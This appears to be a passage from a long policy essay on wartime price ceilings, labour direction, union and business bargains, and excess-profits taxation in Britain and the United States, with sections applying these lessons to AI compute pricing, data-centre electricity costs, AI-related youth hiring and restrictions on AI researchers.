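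Price controls are also easier to enforce on large companies than on small shops. Rockoff (1981), in *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, found that the biggest American firms mostly complied, but that their compliance depended on the other controls. A company that could not get more steel or bid for more workers had less to gain from raising its prices.

### Did the ceilings stop inflation or postpone it?

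Critics say American price ceilings only appeared to control inflation. The Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls* argues that "only the legally revealed prices were controlled", and that people paid the rest in other ways. They add that prices jumped in 1946, when most of the ceilings lapsed. In their view, households had built up cash and war bonds that they couldn't spend, and prices rose as soon as they could spend them.

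Defenders of the ceilings point to inflation in the First World War, when American price controls were patchy. Consumer prices rose about 19 percent a year from July 1916 to the armistice, though the war took only about a fifth of the country's resources in 1918. Canada is an even clearer case. Higgins notes that living costs there rose 55 percent in the first war, when war spending never reached 10 percent of national output. In the second, when war spending passed 50 percent, living costs had risen less than half as much by late 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites an estimate that American controls kept prices more than 30 percent below where they would otherwise have been.

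Price controls only delayed some of the inflation, as critics say, but the delay was useful. The government bought two-fifths of national output at the lower prices, and Americans saved about a quarter of their after-tax income in the middle years of the war, which reduced the pressure on the ceilings. Those savers bore much of the cost later, because their money bought less after 1946. In *Drastic Measures* (1984), Rockoff concludes that controls can do more good than harm in some situations, especially when they are temporary. The American figures suggest that controls also need to be broad and enforceable. Over the winter of 1942–43, when enforcement was weak and some foods were exempt, prices still rose at an annual rate of 9 to 11 percent. They leveled off only after officials had added subsidies and ceiling prices that shoppers could check.

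### Why people accepted it

In a Gallup survey of August 1942, 71 percent of Americans approved of freezing wages, salaries and food costs, and support was about as high among farmers as among city people. The farm lobby was fighting the ceilings in Congress at the time, so its leaders apparently cared more about higher prices than most farmers did. Morgenthau wanted to ration many goods simply to reduce spending, but officials had found that the public resisted rationing unless it could see a shortage.

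The system also used local volunteers. Soon after fuel-oil rationing began, the Office of Price Administration (OPA) reported 55,000 paid staff and 106,000 volunteers, and the number of volunteers had reached 325,000 during the big ration registrations. An applicant for tyres faced people from the same town, who knew whether he drove to a war plant. Volunteers also visited shops to compare prices with the official list, and the OPA's *O.P.A. Bulletin for Schools and Colleges, June 1943* (1943) asked teachers to help in shops as price assistants. The volunteers had printed price lists, investigators and courts behind them, so MR Online, a socialist site, goes too far in treating their work as proof that working people can regulate business with little supervision.

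Goodwill toward the controls declined over time. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Wartime Prices and Trade Board* dates the decline in Canada to 1943, when unions called the board arbitrary and farmers complained of discrimination. The government maintained the controls with more subsidies and promises of postwar social reform.

### Which AI prices a government might cap

Voters are most likely to ask for help with prices they pay themselves. IDC, the market research firm that forecast the 29 percent rise in phone prices, also expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026. A price ceiling on phones would not relieve the memory shortage, because memory makers would sell more to the AI companies. To keep cheap phones on sale, officials would have to reserve memory for them.

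PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states from New Jersey to Illinois, has already capped an electricity price. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a later year, and households pay for those promises through their bills. Since June 2026 the price has been $329 per megawatt a day, up from $29 two years earlier, and PJM's independent monitor blames data centres for a large part of the rise. Under pressure from Pennsylvania's governor, PJM agreed to cap the price in two auctions, and the price hit the cap both times. In the second, for the year from June 2027, PJM bought about 6,600 megawatts less than it needed for its safety margin. It estimated that without the cap the price would have been about $530 instead of $333.

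A price of $530 would probably have added little supply for 2027, because new power plants take years to build. For that year the cap mostly shares out a fixed supply and saves customers money, much as the ceiling on pressure cookers did. But if investors expect the cap to last into the 2030s, some won't build plants.

To get more copper, lead and zinc without lifting the price ceilings, wartime officials paid mines a premium only on output above a quota, usually based on 1941 production. High-cost mines opened, and the government did not have to pay the higher price on every ton. An electricity regulator could likewise pay more to new plants than to old ones, and a government that wanted more memory chips could guarantee a price for the output of new factories. Both would have to stop existing producers from passing off old capacity as new.

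Start-ups and universities might ask for a ceiling on the price of chip time. Data centres would still have the chips they had already installed, so for a year or so a ceiling would mostly affect who got the hours. But cloud companies could insist that customers also buy storage and support at a high price, as wartime grocers made people buy unwanted goods to get scarce ones. Companies that own chips could keep more of them for their own use. A lasting ceiling would also discourage these companies from buying new chips, unless the government exempted new data centres.

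The hardest price to control would be the price of access to the strongest AI models. If a government capped subscription prices, a company could tighten its usage limits or quietly answer some questions with a weaker, cheaper model, as wartime butchers put more fat in hamburger. The government might do better to give every adult a monthly computing allowance to spend with any provider, like ration points, and pay the companies for it. That would take compute from other users, so officials would need to decide whose share to cut. They would also need to check the quality of the service. A wartime volunteer with a price list could catch a grocer overcharging, but catching a company that had swapped in a weaker model would require regular tests through ordinary customers' accounts.

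## Direction of labour and the bargain with unions

Wage ceilings helped hold prices down but limited how far a war plant could outbid other employers for workers, so governments needed other ways to get people into the right jobs and keep them there. Britain let its labour minister send almost anyone to almost any job. The United States never went that far, and relied on the draft, hiring rules and a bargain with the unions.

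### Britain under Bevin

Ernest Bevin had built up Britain's largest union before Churchill made him Minister of Labour in May 1940. For the first year he rarely used his power to direct workers. According to *Manpower*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war economy, the factories were short mainly of skilled men, so moving untrained people would have done little good. Bevin also feared that compulsion would embitter workers who remembered the unemployment of the 1930s. Members of Parliament and newspapers kept complaining that he was too slow.

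His main instrument was the Essential Work Order of March 1941, which bound employers as well as workers. A worker in a listed firm needed a government officer's permission to leave, and the firm needed the same permission to dismiss him, except for serious misconduct. The firm had to guarantee his weekly wage even when it had no work for him, and the ministry listed only firms with acceptable pay and conditions. By the end of 1941 the orders covered about 29,000 undertakings and nearly six million workers.

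Campbell (1941), in *The Scaffolding of Servitude*, attacked the orders from the left as a "great legal transformation" of the worker's status, which union leaders had helped to bring in. He was right about the legal change, but workers also gained something, because their employers could no longer sack them. In May 1946, a year after Germany's surrender, about 2.9 million people were still subject to the controls, according to the minister's estimate in Hansard.

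Finding more workers was harder than keeping them. From the spring of 1941 women registered by age group, and officials interviewed those who seemed free to move. By late August 1.56 million had registered and 428,000 had been interviewed, but only about 61,000 of those interviewed had gone into war industry or the women's services. Most of the women without paid jobs were running households for other people.

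Parliament extended conscription to women in December 1941. The government first called up unmarried women between twenty and thirty, and childless widows, according to UK Parliament's *National Service Act 1941*. They could choose the women's services, civil defence or essential industry. In a wartime survey of 2,683 women, 46 percent approved of compulsory direction outright, 27 percent approved with conditions and 14 percent opposed it, according to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*.

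Workers' consent had limits. The government had banned strikes in 1940, and in January 1942 it prosecuted about a thousand miners who had struck at Betteshanger colliery in Kent. Three union officials went to prison. The rest of the miners stayed out until the government released the officials, and hardly anyone paid the fines.

### Manpower budgets

From 1942 the War Cabinet planned the whole war effort around the number of people available. Every July the Ministry of Labour counted unemployment insurance books to estimate the workforce. Departments then submitted claims for workers, as the American agencies did for steel, and the Cabinet cut the claims to match the number available.

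In the autumn of 1942 the claims for the eighteen months to December 1943 came to 2.69 million men and women, and the ministry thought it could find 1.6 million. Churchill proposed the cuts himself. They meant, among other things, that the air force would have about 89 fewer squadrons by mid-1944 than it had planned. *Manpower*, a later chapter of the official history with the same title, compares the final plan with what happened:

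| July 1942 to December 1943 | Planned change in workforce, thousands | Actual change, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | +350 | +336 |
| Army | +507 | +524 |
| Air force | +303 | +301 |
| Aircraft production | +259 | +307 |
| Ministry of Supply (mostly army equipment) | −165 | −186 |
| Other essential industries and services | +163 | +128 |

The armed forces together ended within a thousand people of their target. Essential civilian industries fell about a fifth short, because wages there were lower and the government had less information about them. The aircraft ministry's first allocation was 503,000 people, but officials halved it in 1943 after concluding that the ministry had greatly exaggerated its needs.

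Coal was the worst failure. Ministers let miners leave for the army and the factories in 1940, and then could not get enough of them back. From the end of 1943 the government chose some conscripts by ballot and sent them to the mines instead of the army. People called them "Bevin boys".

### The American alternative

The United States could manage with less compulsion because it had more people to spare. *Mobilizing Labor* and *Allocating Labor Supply*, two more chapters of the Budget Bureau's history, describe what officials did. Unemployment fell from about 9 million in July 1940 to 780,000 in September 1943, and the number of women in the workforce rose from 13.8 million to a peak of 18.7 million. *Mobilizing Labor* describes officials in 1942 as "shadowboxing" with a problem that had not yet developed. By the time the problem did develop, most people thought the worst of the war was over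 and did not want new controls.

Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 under Paul McNutt but gave it little authority. It relied mainly on local agreements, in which employers in essential industries promised not to hire a worker from another essential firm unless he had a *certificate of availability* from his old employer or the public employment service. Officials refused few requests for certificates, and a worker who was refused could always get himself fired to get around the rule. In November 1943, officials turned down 2.3 percent of requests in the San Francisco Bay area and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles.

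Job turnover was very high. In September 1943, 6.3 percent of manufacturing workers quit and 8.2 percent left in total, a rate that would replace almost the whole workforce in a year. Boeing's Seattle plant had hired 250,000 people since June 1940 but employed only 39,000 in June 1943.

In September 1943 the government announced a stricter plan for the West Coast, under which the employment service sent workers first to the most urgent plants and capped each plant's workforce. Turnover did not fall, but *Allocating Labor Supply* credits the plan with making employers ask for more realistic numbers of workers and making officials in Washington place new contracts elsewhere.

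The draft was the nearest thing to compulsory direction of labour. Men in essential jobs could get a deferment, so leaving the job was risky. But some 6,500 local boards decided who was deferred, and Congress protected farm workers so strongly that by September 1943 the boards had deferred 47 percent of men of military age in farming, against 7 percent in other work. In December 1944 the draft authorities announced that a deferred man who changed jobs without permission might be called up at once. The army took about 45,000 of these "job-jumpers", put them in camps briefly and then offered to let them return to their old jobs, which nearly all did.

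Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944. Unions, employers and farm groups all opposed it, and Time called it "politically impossible to get". Letters from workers about bosses who stretched two days' work over two weeks also made congressmen doubt that there was a real labour shortage (Time, *A Congress Unconvinced*). Their doubts had some basis, since the War Production Board traced the tight labour supply in 1944 to particular skills, plants and towns rather than to the total number of workers. The House passed a narrower bill in early 1945, and the Senate rejected the final version that April.

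### The American bargain, clause by clause

The US government worried more about strikes than about shortages. In 1941 the National Defense Mediation Board, made up of employers, unionists and public members, settled 96 of its 118 cases. It collapsed that November after refusing to recommend a *union shop*, in which every worker has to join the union, at coal mines owned by steel companies. Two members from the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the newer of the two big union federations, resigned, and the board could not function without them.

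After Pearl Harbor, Congress seemed likely to pass a harsh law against strikes. To head it off, Roosevelt invited twelve employers and twelve union leaders to Washington. They agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts and that a new board should settle disputes, but they deadlocked over whether the board could consider the union shop. On 23 December Roosevelt thanked them for what they had agreed and did not exclude any subject from the board's authority, which in effect gave the unions their way. The resulting bargain had four parts.

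Union leaders pledged that their unions would not strike for the duration of the war, but breaking the pledge carried no legal penalty. Pizzolato describes the pledge as strategic as well as patriotic, because wartime strikes turned the public against unions.

In exchange, unions got seats on the National War Labor Board, created in January 1942 with four members each from unions, employers and the public. The president's order empowered it to "finally determine" disputes. That amounted to compulsory arbitration, which neither side had proposed in December 1941. If a firm defied the board, the government could seize it, as it did Montgomery Ward.

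The third part was wage restraint. Under the *Little Steel formula* of July 1942, named after a case involving several smaller steel companies, the board allowed general raises that brought a group of workers' pay to at most 15 percent above its January 1941 level, because living costs had risen by that much. A worker who had earned 80 cents an hour in January 1941 could go up to 92, so if earlier raises had already taken him to 90, he could get 2 cents more. The board made exceptions for very low pay, for unequal pay between plants and for women doing the same work as men, according to *National War Labor Board, World War II*.

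The formula stayed fixed as prices rose. By the end of 1943 the official index had risen 23.4 percent since January 1941, so the man on 92 cents needed almost 99 to buy what he had bought before. Longer hours and promotions made up the difference for many people, but the unions could see that corporations were doing better. Gropman cites an estimate that corporate profits, after tax and inflation, more than doubled by the height of the war, while labour gained 21 percent.

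Union leaders therefore needed something to show for their restraint, and the fourth part provided it. Under *maintenance of membership*, nobody had to join a union, but members had to stay until the contract expired. They usually had fifteen days to leave before this rule took effect. The arrangement was a compromise between what the unions and the employers wanted. The board could also punish strikes by refusing the clause, as it did in 1942 to union branches at Monsanto after 700 men had struck for five days. Time noted that this was the second such penalty in two weeks.

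Unions gained from the wartime bargain. Their membership rose from about 9 million to 15 million during the war, and Lichtenstein, in *Defending the No-Strike Pledge*, adds that firms which had long kept unions out, such as Ford, signed contracts. In the First World War, unions had observed a similar truce under a board with no power to enforce its decisions. They lost big strikes in 1919, and by 1933 their membership had fallen from 5 million to 3 million, according to the NLRB's *Pre-Wagner Act Labor Relations*. The Second World War clause protected unions better than a promise of postwar goodwill could have.

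### The coal strikes

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers, had accepted the bargain reluctantly. His members did dangerous work, and food prices in mining towns had risen steeply. In the spring of 1943 he demanded $2 more a day, far above the Little Steel limit, and refused to argue the case before the board. About half a million miners stopped work on 1 May. Roosevelt ordered the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, to take over the mines, but the miners struck again twice in June.

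The board had little to threaten the miners with. Nearly all of them already belonged to the union, so they did not need maintenance of membership, and soldiers could not dig coal.

On 25 June Congress passed the Smith-Connally Act over Roosevelt's veto. It gave the president clear power to seize struck plants and made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant. Elsewhere, a union had to give thirty days' notice and hold a ballot before striking. Roosevelt had warned that the ballot would encourage strikes, and he was largely right. Workers usually voted to strike, often using the official ballot to put pressure on the War Labor Board. In his veto message, Roosevelt also asked Congress to let him draft men up to the age of 65 for noncombatant service, which would have covered strikers.

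The miners struck again in November, and Ickes then agreed to a raise of about $1.50 a day. Much of it was pay for underground travel and a longer working day, so officials could say the hourly formula had survived. But it was clear that the union had broken the no-strike pledge and got most of what it wanted.

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show how far the pledge held:

| Year | Strikes | Workers involved, millions | Working days lost, millions |
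|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 4,288 | 2.4 | 23.0 |
| 1942 | 2,968 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1943 | 3,752 | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| 1944 | 4,956 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| 1946 | 4,985 | 4.6 | 116.0 |

There were more strikes in 1944 than before the pledge, but they were short, averaging about four days per striker compared with nearly ten in 1941. Most were *wildcat* strikes, which workers start without their union's approval. Wetzel, in the activist essay *The Origins of the Union Shop*, estimates that 12 percent of American workers joined one between 1943 and the end of the war, which is believable given the official counts. Coal was the only industry where workers as a whole withdrew their consent, and even in 1943 strikes took up well under 1 percent of working time. The strikes of 1946 suggest that a good deal of anger had also built up under the pledge.

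### What the 2026 job studies found

Bevin's planners faced a "famine of men". The usual fear about AI is the opposite, that employers will stop needing people in some occupations.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June. It finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Older workers showed no such gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals, and was largest where AI does tasks in place of people.

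Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates instead. The Stanford team tested for that, and the gap remained. The team itself raises doubts that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks after allowing for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys. The team calls its findings descriptive and does not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

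In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey for June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change this result.

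Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll data. French evidence also points to hiring. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Departures had fallen as well, and firms that used AI heavily had about as many employees as other firms.

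### What carries over from the labour controls

Most of the wartime labour controls would be useless if AI created a surplus of workers. Requiring a certificate to leave a job, for example, serves no purpose when employers want to abolish the job. The closer precedent is 1945, when the government offered returning veterans unemployment pay and college places.

The part of Bevin's order that stopped employers dismissing people without permission looks more promising. But the studies suggest that young people are losing out because firms don't hire them. A ban on dismissals would protect a 45-year-old accountant and might make her firm even less willing to take on a trainee. A government would help trainees more by paying part of their wages, or by making the hiring of trainees a condition of public contracts.

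A manpower budget would be useful as a forecast, though wartime experience suggests that its timing may be wrong. In 1940 Britain's planners got the size of the coming labour shortage roughly right but expected it too soon. American officials predicted a general shortage from early 1942, but it didn't arrive until the autumn of 1943, and by then they had prepared very little. Governments could at least prepare support for displaced workers now and decide in advance which figures would trigger it, without having to predict the year.

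The wartime bargain with unions applies better to an AI transition than the wartime controls on labour do. If a hospital chain wanted AI to handle its billing, a board of employers, unions and public members could approve the change on condition that the chain dismisses nobody for two years and keeps hiring trainees at four-fifths of the usual rate, while the union agrees not to strike over it. Unions have already won similar protections without a board. The Hollywood writers' contract of 2023, which followed a strike of nearly five months, stops studios from making writers use AI.

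The coal strikes suggest that the terms of such a deal would need a review every few months. The Little Steel formula capped wage increases at a fixed percentage while prices kept rising, and AI is changing faster than wartime prices did. A board also works only while both sides stay on it. The 1941 mediation board collapsed after its CIO members resigned, as did the Korean War wage board after labour walked out ten years later.

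The greatest difficulty is that American unions are now much weaker. In 1945 they represented about a third of workers outside farming. Today about one worker in ten belongs to a union, and about 6 percent in private firms. The young people in the Stanford data were never hired, so they are not union members at those firms. A wartime union could also offer a valuable promise not to strike, since a strike would stop the supply of tanks. If AI can do the work, a strike by billing clerks may only speed up their replacement. Unions of nurses, electricians or dockers would have more to offer, but their members are in less danger of being replaced.

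### Limits on AI researchers

The few people who know how to train the strongest AI models do resemble the toolmakers of 1940. In 2025, companies reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million to change employers. A government might want to assign them to a national project, or stop them from leaving one.

The US government would struggle to direct labour legally. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court described "the right to change employers" as the worker's defence against bad treatment. The Court had accepted the military draft in 1918, so Congress might be able to conscript researchers in a major war, but it has never passed a civilian service law, so courts have not ruled on one. Private restrictions on changing jobs are weak too, because California,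 where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor.

Banning people from one kind of work would be easier to defend than ordering them to do another. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many American engineers left those firms within days. A similar rule could apply to work for foreign AI developers during an agreed pause. It would not apply to foreign researchers who went home, and many of the people in American laboratories come from abroad.

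Orders would also do little to improve the quality of the work. Even with Bevin's powers, British officials found that skilled men did not want to move and their employers did not want to release them. They got further with *dilution*, which meant splitting a skilled job so less experienced people could do parts of it. AI companies now do much the same by giving parts of research to their own models, so controlling the researchers would give a government less control over the research each year.

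In 1941 and 1942 the American employment service lost many of its best people to private firms and other agencies that paid more, just when it needed them to allocate workers. A public office that tests AI models faces a similar risk because it competes with much richer employers. Congress can let it pay close to what those employers pay, which requires no power to direct where people work.

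## Why business consented in wartime

Manufacturers also bargained with the government, starting earlier than the unions. In the summer of 1940, many would not begin defence work until they knew who would pay for the new factories and how much profit they could keep. The terms they got over the next two years largely explain why the American government seldom had to force a firm to take an order.

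### Waiting for terms

In June 1940 Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 military aircraft. Seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33, according to *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen 1944), an official War Production Board study. Manufacturers of light armour plate were also waiting to learn how fast they could write off the new machinery against tax. In October *Fortune* found that 77 percent of the executives it surveyed had reservations about rearmament work. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group that cites the survey, stresses the executives' dislike of Roosevelt's government, but they had financial reasons too.

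At the end of the First World War the government had cancelled orders abruptly, leaving companies with factories they could not use. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 capped profits on warships and military aircraft. Ordinary tax rules made expansion riskier still, because companies had to deduct the cost of a building over about twenty years and a machine over about ten, while a defence plant might have no customers after three. The Treasury offered to approve a faster write-off in advance if the secretary of war or the navy certified that a plant would be useless after its contract ended. The secretaries generally refused because they could not know this.

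The oddest refusal came from Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* describes how the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government bank left over from the Depression, offered to lend the company the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati at 3 percent. Curtiss-Wright would own the plant and repay $800 from the price of each engine it sold to the government. If the orders stopped, the repayments would stop too. Clifford Durr, the bank's general counsel, thought the offer was a gift.

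Curtiss-Wright turned it down, partly because profits were capped and the $800 would have made its profit on each engine look larger than it was. Tax may have been another reason. Allen notes that any debt the government forgave under such loans would be taxable income unless the company scrapped the plant and claimed the loss.

Some New Dealers called all this a strike by capital, but Washington caused part of the delay. Officials had drafted a faster tax write-off by 3 July and wanted Congress to pass it at once. Roosevelt and the congressional leaders insisted on passing it only together with a new tax on excess profits. In August the two tax committees considered both measures, along with the suspension of the profit cap, in the hearings published as *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940). The combined law did not pass until 8 October.

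### Contracts and credit

In the First World War, some contracts paid a firm its costs plus a percentage of them, so a firm that spent more earned more. Congress soon outlawed the practice, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. The cost-plus-fixed-fee contract of the Second World War set the fee in advance, based on an estimate. If the army expected a batch of tanks to cost $10 million and agreed to a fee of $500,000, the firm earned $500,000 even if the tanks cost $12 million.

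Reimbursing costs suited a car company building its first bomber, because the company could not lose money by underestimating the cost. But it also had little reason to save money, which was one of Kuznets's complaints about war production. Officials preferred fixed prices once they knew what a weapon ought to cost.

Firms also needed cash for wages and materials before the government paid them. An old law stopped contractors from using money the government owed them as security for a loan. Congress lifted that restriction in the autumn of 1940, so a company could borrow from its bank against a government contract. From March 1942 the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission also guaranteed most of the value of many bank loans to contractors, so the government bore most of the risk on those loans if a contractor failed. By the end of the war they had backed roughly $10 billion of credit.

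### One plant, with and without the tax break

The law of October 1940 let a firm deduct the cost of a certified defence plant from its taxable profits over five years. If the emergency ended sooner, the firm could deduct the rest at once. To see how much the deduction was worth, suppose a plant costs $10 million, with $4 million for the building and $6 million for machinery. It earns $3 million a year after wages and materials. The firm's other business has already used up its exempt profits, so the 90 percent excess profits tax of 1942 applies to all of the plant's taxable profit.

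| $ million | Ordinary depreciation | Five-year write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction each year | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Taxable profit each year | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Tax each year | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| Cash left each year | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| Cash left over five years | 5.10 | 10.50 |
| Tax refund promised for after the war | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Cost not yet deducted after five years | 6.00 | 0 |

With the write-off, the firm gets its $10 million back within five years, even if the plant is worthless afterwards. Without it, the firm gets back about $6.1 million in that time, including the promised refund. If it then abandoned the plant, it could deduct the $6 million of the plant's cost it had not yet deducted, but at an ordinary tax rate of 40 percent that would save only $2.4 million, and only if the firm had profits or could carry the loss back to earlier years. Even with that saving, it would be about $1.5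 million short.

If the plant stayed useful after the war, the firm that took the write-off had no deductions left and paid more tax later. At a constant tax rate, the break would have amounted to an interest-free loan. It was worth more because firms took the deductions when the rate was 90 percent instead of later, when it was about 40. In this example, the firm gains about $2.5 million overall. The excess profits tax, which business hated, made the tax break much more valuable.

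But in 1940 nobody knew that the rate would reach 90 percent. The new tax started at 25 to 50 percent, which helps explain why the write-off attracted less investment than its designers had hoped. Firms used it for about $6.5 billion of plant, but the projects the War Department certified averaged less than $300,000. Hans Klagsbrunn, Durr's deputy, pointed out that the tax break shortened the period of risk but did not eliminate the risk.

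The Treasury worried about firms getting plants at public expense. An early draft of the law required an owner who wanted to alter a written-off plant to ask the army or navy, which could refuse and buy the plant for as little as a dollar. An owner who went ahead without asking would have faced a penalty equal to the plant's undeducted cost. The president's advisory commission replied that nobody would invest on those terms. Congress replaced them with certificates showing either that the government had not covered the plant's cost through the prices it paid or that the contract protected the government's interest. Applications piled up, and in February 1942 Congress abolished the certificates, backdating the change to 1940.

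### Plants the government owned

The advisory commission also tried a contract under which a firm borrowed from a bank to build a plant and the government repaid the cost in sixty monthly instalments. The aim was to keep private banks financing defence. But repayments could not begin until the plant was finished and certified. The government also had to keep enough money on hand to pay off the whole balance, so it was paying interest on loans it could have repaid.

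Durr's simpler idea was that the government should own what it paid for. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which built or bought factories and leased them to manufacturers, often for a dollar a year. The manufacturer ran the plant and usually had an option to buy it after the war.

Under this arrangement, the firm in the worked example would put no money into the $10 million plant. If demand disappeared, the firm could hand the plant back. If it wanted to keep the plant, a common formula for the price was cost less depreciation, or about $6 million after five years. David Ginsburg, a lawyer for the advisory commission, had argued that letting arbitrators set the price would amount to giving plants away, because the arbitrators would value them in a glutted postwar market. The commission adopted cost less depreciation as the standard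 but also let firms negotiate.

American Affairs counts more than 2,300 of the corporation's facilities, worth $9.2 billion, including nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber capacity and 71 percent of its aircraft and engine capacity. By its figures, the corporation paid for about 35 percent of all manufacturing investment, because the $6.5 billion of plant that used the tax break was a quarter of the total, which was therefore about $26 billion. American Affairs also says that the corporation paid for about two-thirds of the period's new private industrial capacity, but that is about the share financed by the government as a whole, including plants that the army and navy paid for directly.

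The corporation also took on risk for machine tool makers. Most were small, and many remembered the cancellations of 1918. From the end of 1940 the corporation placed *pool orders*, which guaranteed a market and price for tools before anyone knew which factory would need them, and paid 30 percent in advance. Almost half of the machine tools that American firms made between 1941 and 1945 went through this pool.

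At its fastest, the corporation approved a plant within a day of a request from the War Department. It did so by checking very little. Auditors later found that it could not say exactly how much it had invested in each plant or be sure it had recovered all its property.

Its standard terms also assured each firm that a rival was not getting a better deal. Jesse Jones, who ran the parent bank, departed from those terms in 1941. The corporation's staff had agreed terms with Reynolds Metals, which wanted to start smelting aluminium in competition with Alcoa, the country's only producer. Jones stopped the deal and negotiated with Alcoa himself. His contract would have given Alcoa 15 percent of the profits from the government's aluminium plants and covered any losses. If demand fell, the government's plants would have had to cut output by twice as much as Alcoa's own. Congress and the New Dealers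 objected, and months passed. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, less than a tenth of the planned new aluminium capacity was ready.

Bethlehem Steel's chief executive had said the new plants would have "no commercial value", and the company held out for better terms than its competitors. Durr resigned that October and warned the bank's directors that the government must never concede it was "weaker than any of its corporations".

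### Antitrust relief and executives on loan

War production required competitors to share designs, divide up orders and meet to discuss supplies, all of which could break the antitrust laws. In 1941 the attorney general, Robert Jackson, promised not to prosecute firms for plans that the defence agencies had approved in advance. In March 1942 Roosevelt agreed that the Justice Department could postpone suits that would interfere with war work. A law that June let the head of the War Production Board exempt particular plans. But the government continued its monopoly case against Alcoa and won on appeal in 1945.

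Businessmen also helped run the controls. Many officials in charge of particular industries were *dollar-a-year men*, executives who took a token salary from the government while their companies kept paying them. Socialist Project points out that they often supervised the industries that employed them, and that some section heads in the materials division came from trade associations. In January 1942 Truman's Senate committee criticised the practice. Nelson replied that he needed people who knew these industries and could not get enough of them on government pay.

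A steel company was more likely to accept a quota from somebody who had run a mill, and officials needed that kind of experience to set a sensible one. But officials risked knowing only what the industry told them. In 1940 they relied on Alcoa for information about aluminium, and Stettinius, who ran the materials division, thought the country was heading for a surplus. When officials worked out what Roosevelt's aircraft programme would need, they found a shortage of at least 600 million pounds.

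### Taxing the profits and taking them back

Douglas, in *Excess Profits Taxation and the Taxpayer*, thought that the moral case for taxing war profits tended to matter far more than the revenue in most wartime debates. The American tax exempted roughly a firm's average earnings from 1936 to 1939, or a set return on its capital if that was better for the firm. The Tax Foundation (1940) called the original bill "drastic" and warned that it could stifle firms without defence orders. A firm that had lost money in the late 1930s had to count its losses in the average, which reduced its exemption.

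From 1942 the excess profits tax rate was 90 percent, and Congress later raised it to 95. The government promised to refund a tenth of the tax after the war, partly so that firms would have money to return to civilian production. At the 90 percent rate, a company kept $10 of each $100 of excess profit at once and was due another $9 later. A separate limit stopped combined taxes from taking more than 80 percent of a company's total income. Firms' after-tax profits still more than doubled.

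Britain taxed excess profits at 100 percent from 1940. The government wanted workers to accept compulsory direction, which would have been hard to ask while their employers grew rich. But a company that keeps none of its extra profit has no reason to control its costs, and in 1941 the Chancellor promised to refund 20 percent after the war. A British firm could therefore expect to keep £20 of every extra £100, before income tax on the refund, and an American firm $19 of every extra $100. The two countries were close despite their headline rates, and the biggest difference was that the British firm had to wait until after the war for all of its share.

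American officials could also reopen the price of a contract. In February 1942 the Supreme Court let Bethlehem Steel keep profits of about 22 percent on ships it had built in the First World War, and said that if the law allowed profiteering, Congress would have to change it. Two months later Congress passed the Renegotiation Act. The original text, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), required a renegotiation clause in new contracts over $100,000. Boards in the army, navy and Maritime Commission could order refunds from contractors. They could also order refunds from subcontractors, as Boyd explains in *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*.

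*Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), the historian Mark Wilson's study of these boards, cites an estimate that renegotiation cut the average pre-tax profit of the firms involved from 18.5 percent of sales to 10.8 percent. Business groups campaigned for repeal, and a Minneapolis pump maker published a pamphlet calling the law a dictatorship over industry. Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, had to refund $3.25 million of its 1942 profits and took the government to court.

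After tax, though, the refund cost Lincoln Electric only about $600,000, because the excess profits tax would have taken most of the rest anyway. Renegotiation may have been most useful at the start of a contract, because the two sides could agree on a rough price and begin work, knowing that officials could correct it later. But firms complained that renegotiation took the most from those that had cut their costs fastest.

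In 1943 Congress moved to give firms an appeal to the Tax Court and put a central board in charge, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The Supreme Court upheld renegotiation in *Lichter v. United States* (1948), describing it as a way to win the war while relying on private enterprise (opinion on OpenJurist).

### Seizures

Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures in labour disputes during the war. Some followed a strike, and others followed an employer's refusal to obey the War Labor Board. The government rarely seized a firm simply for producing badly, but in April 1942 the navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was delivering far too few aircraft.

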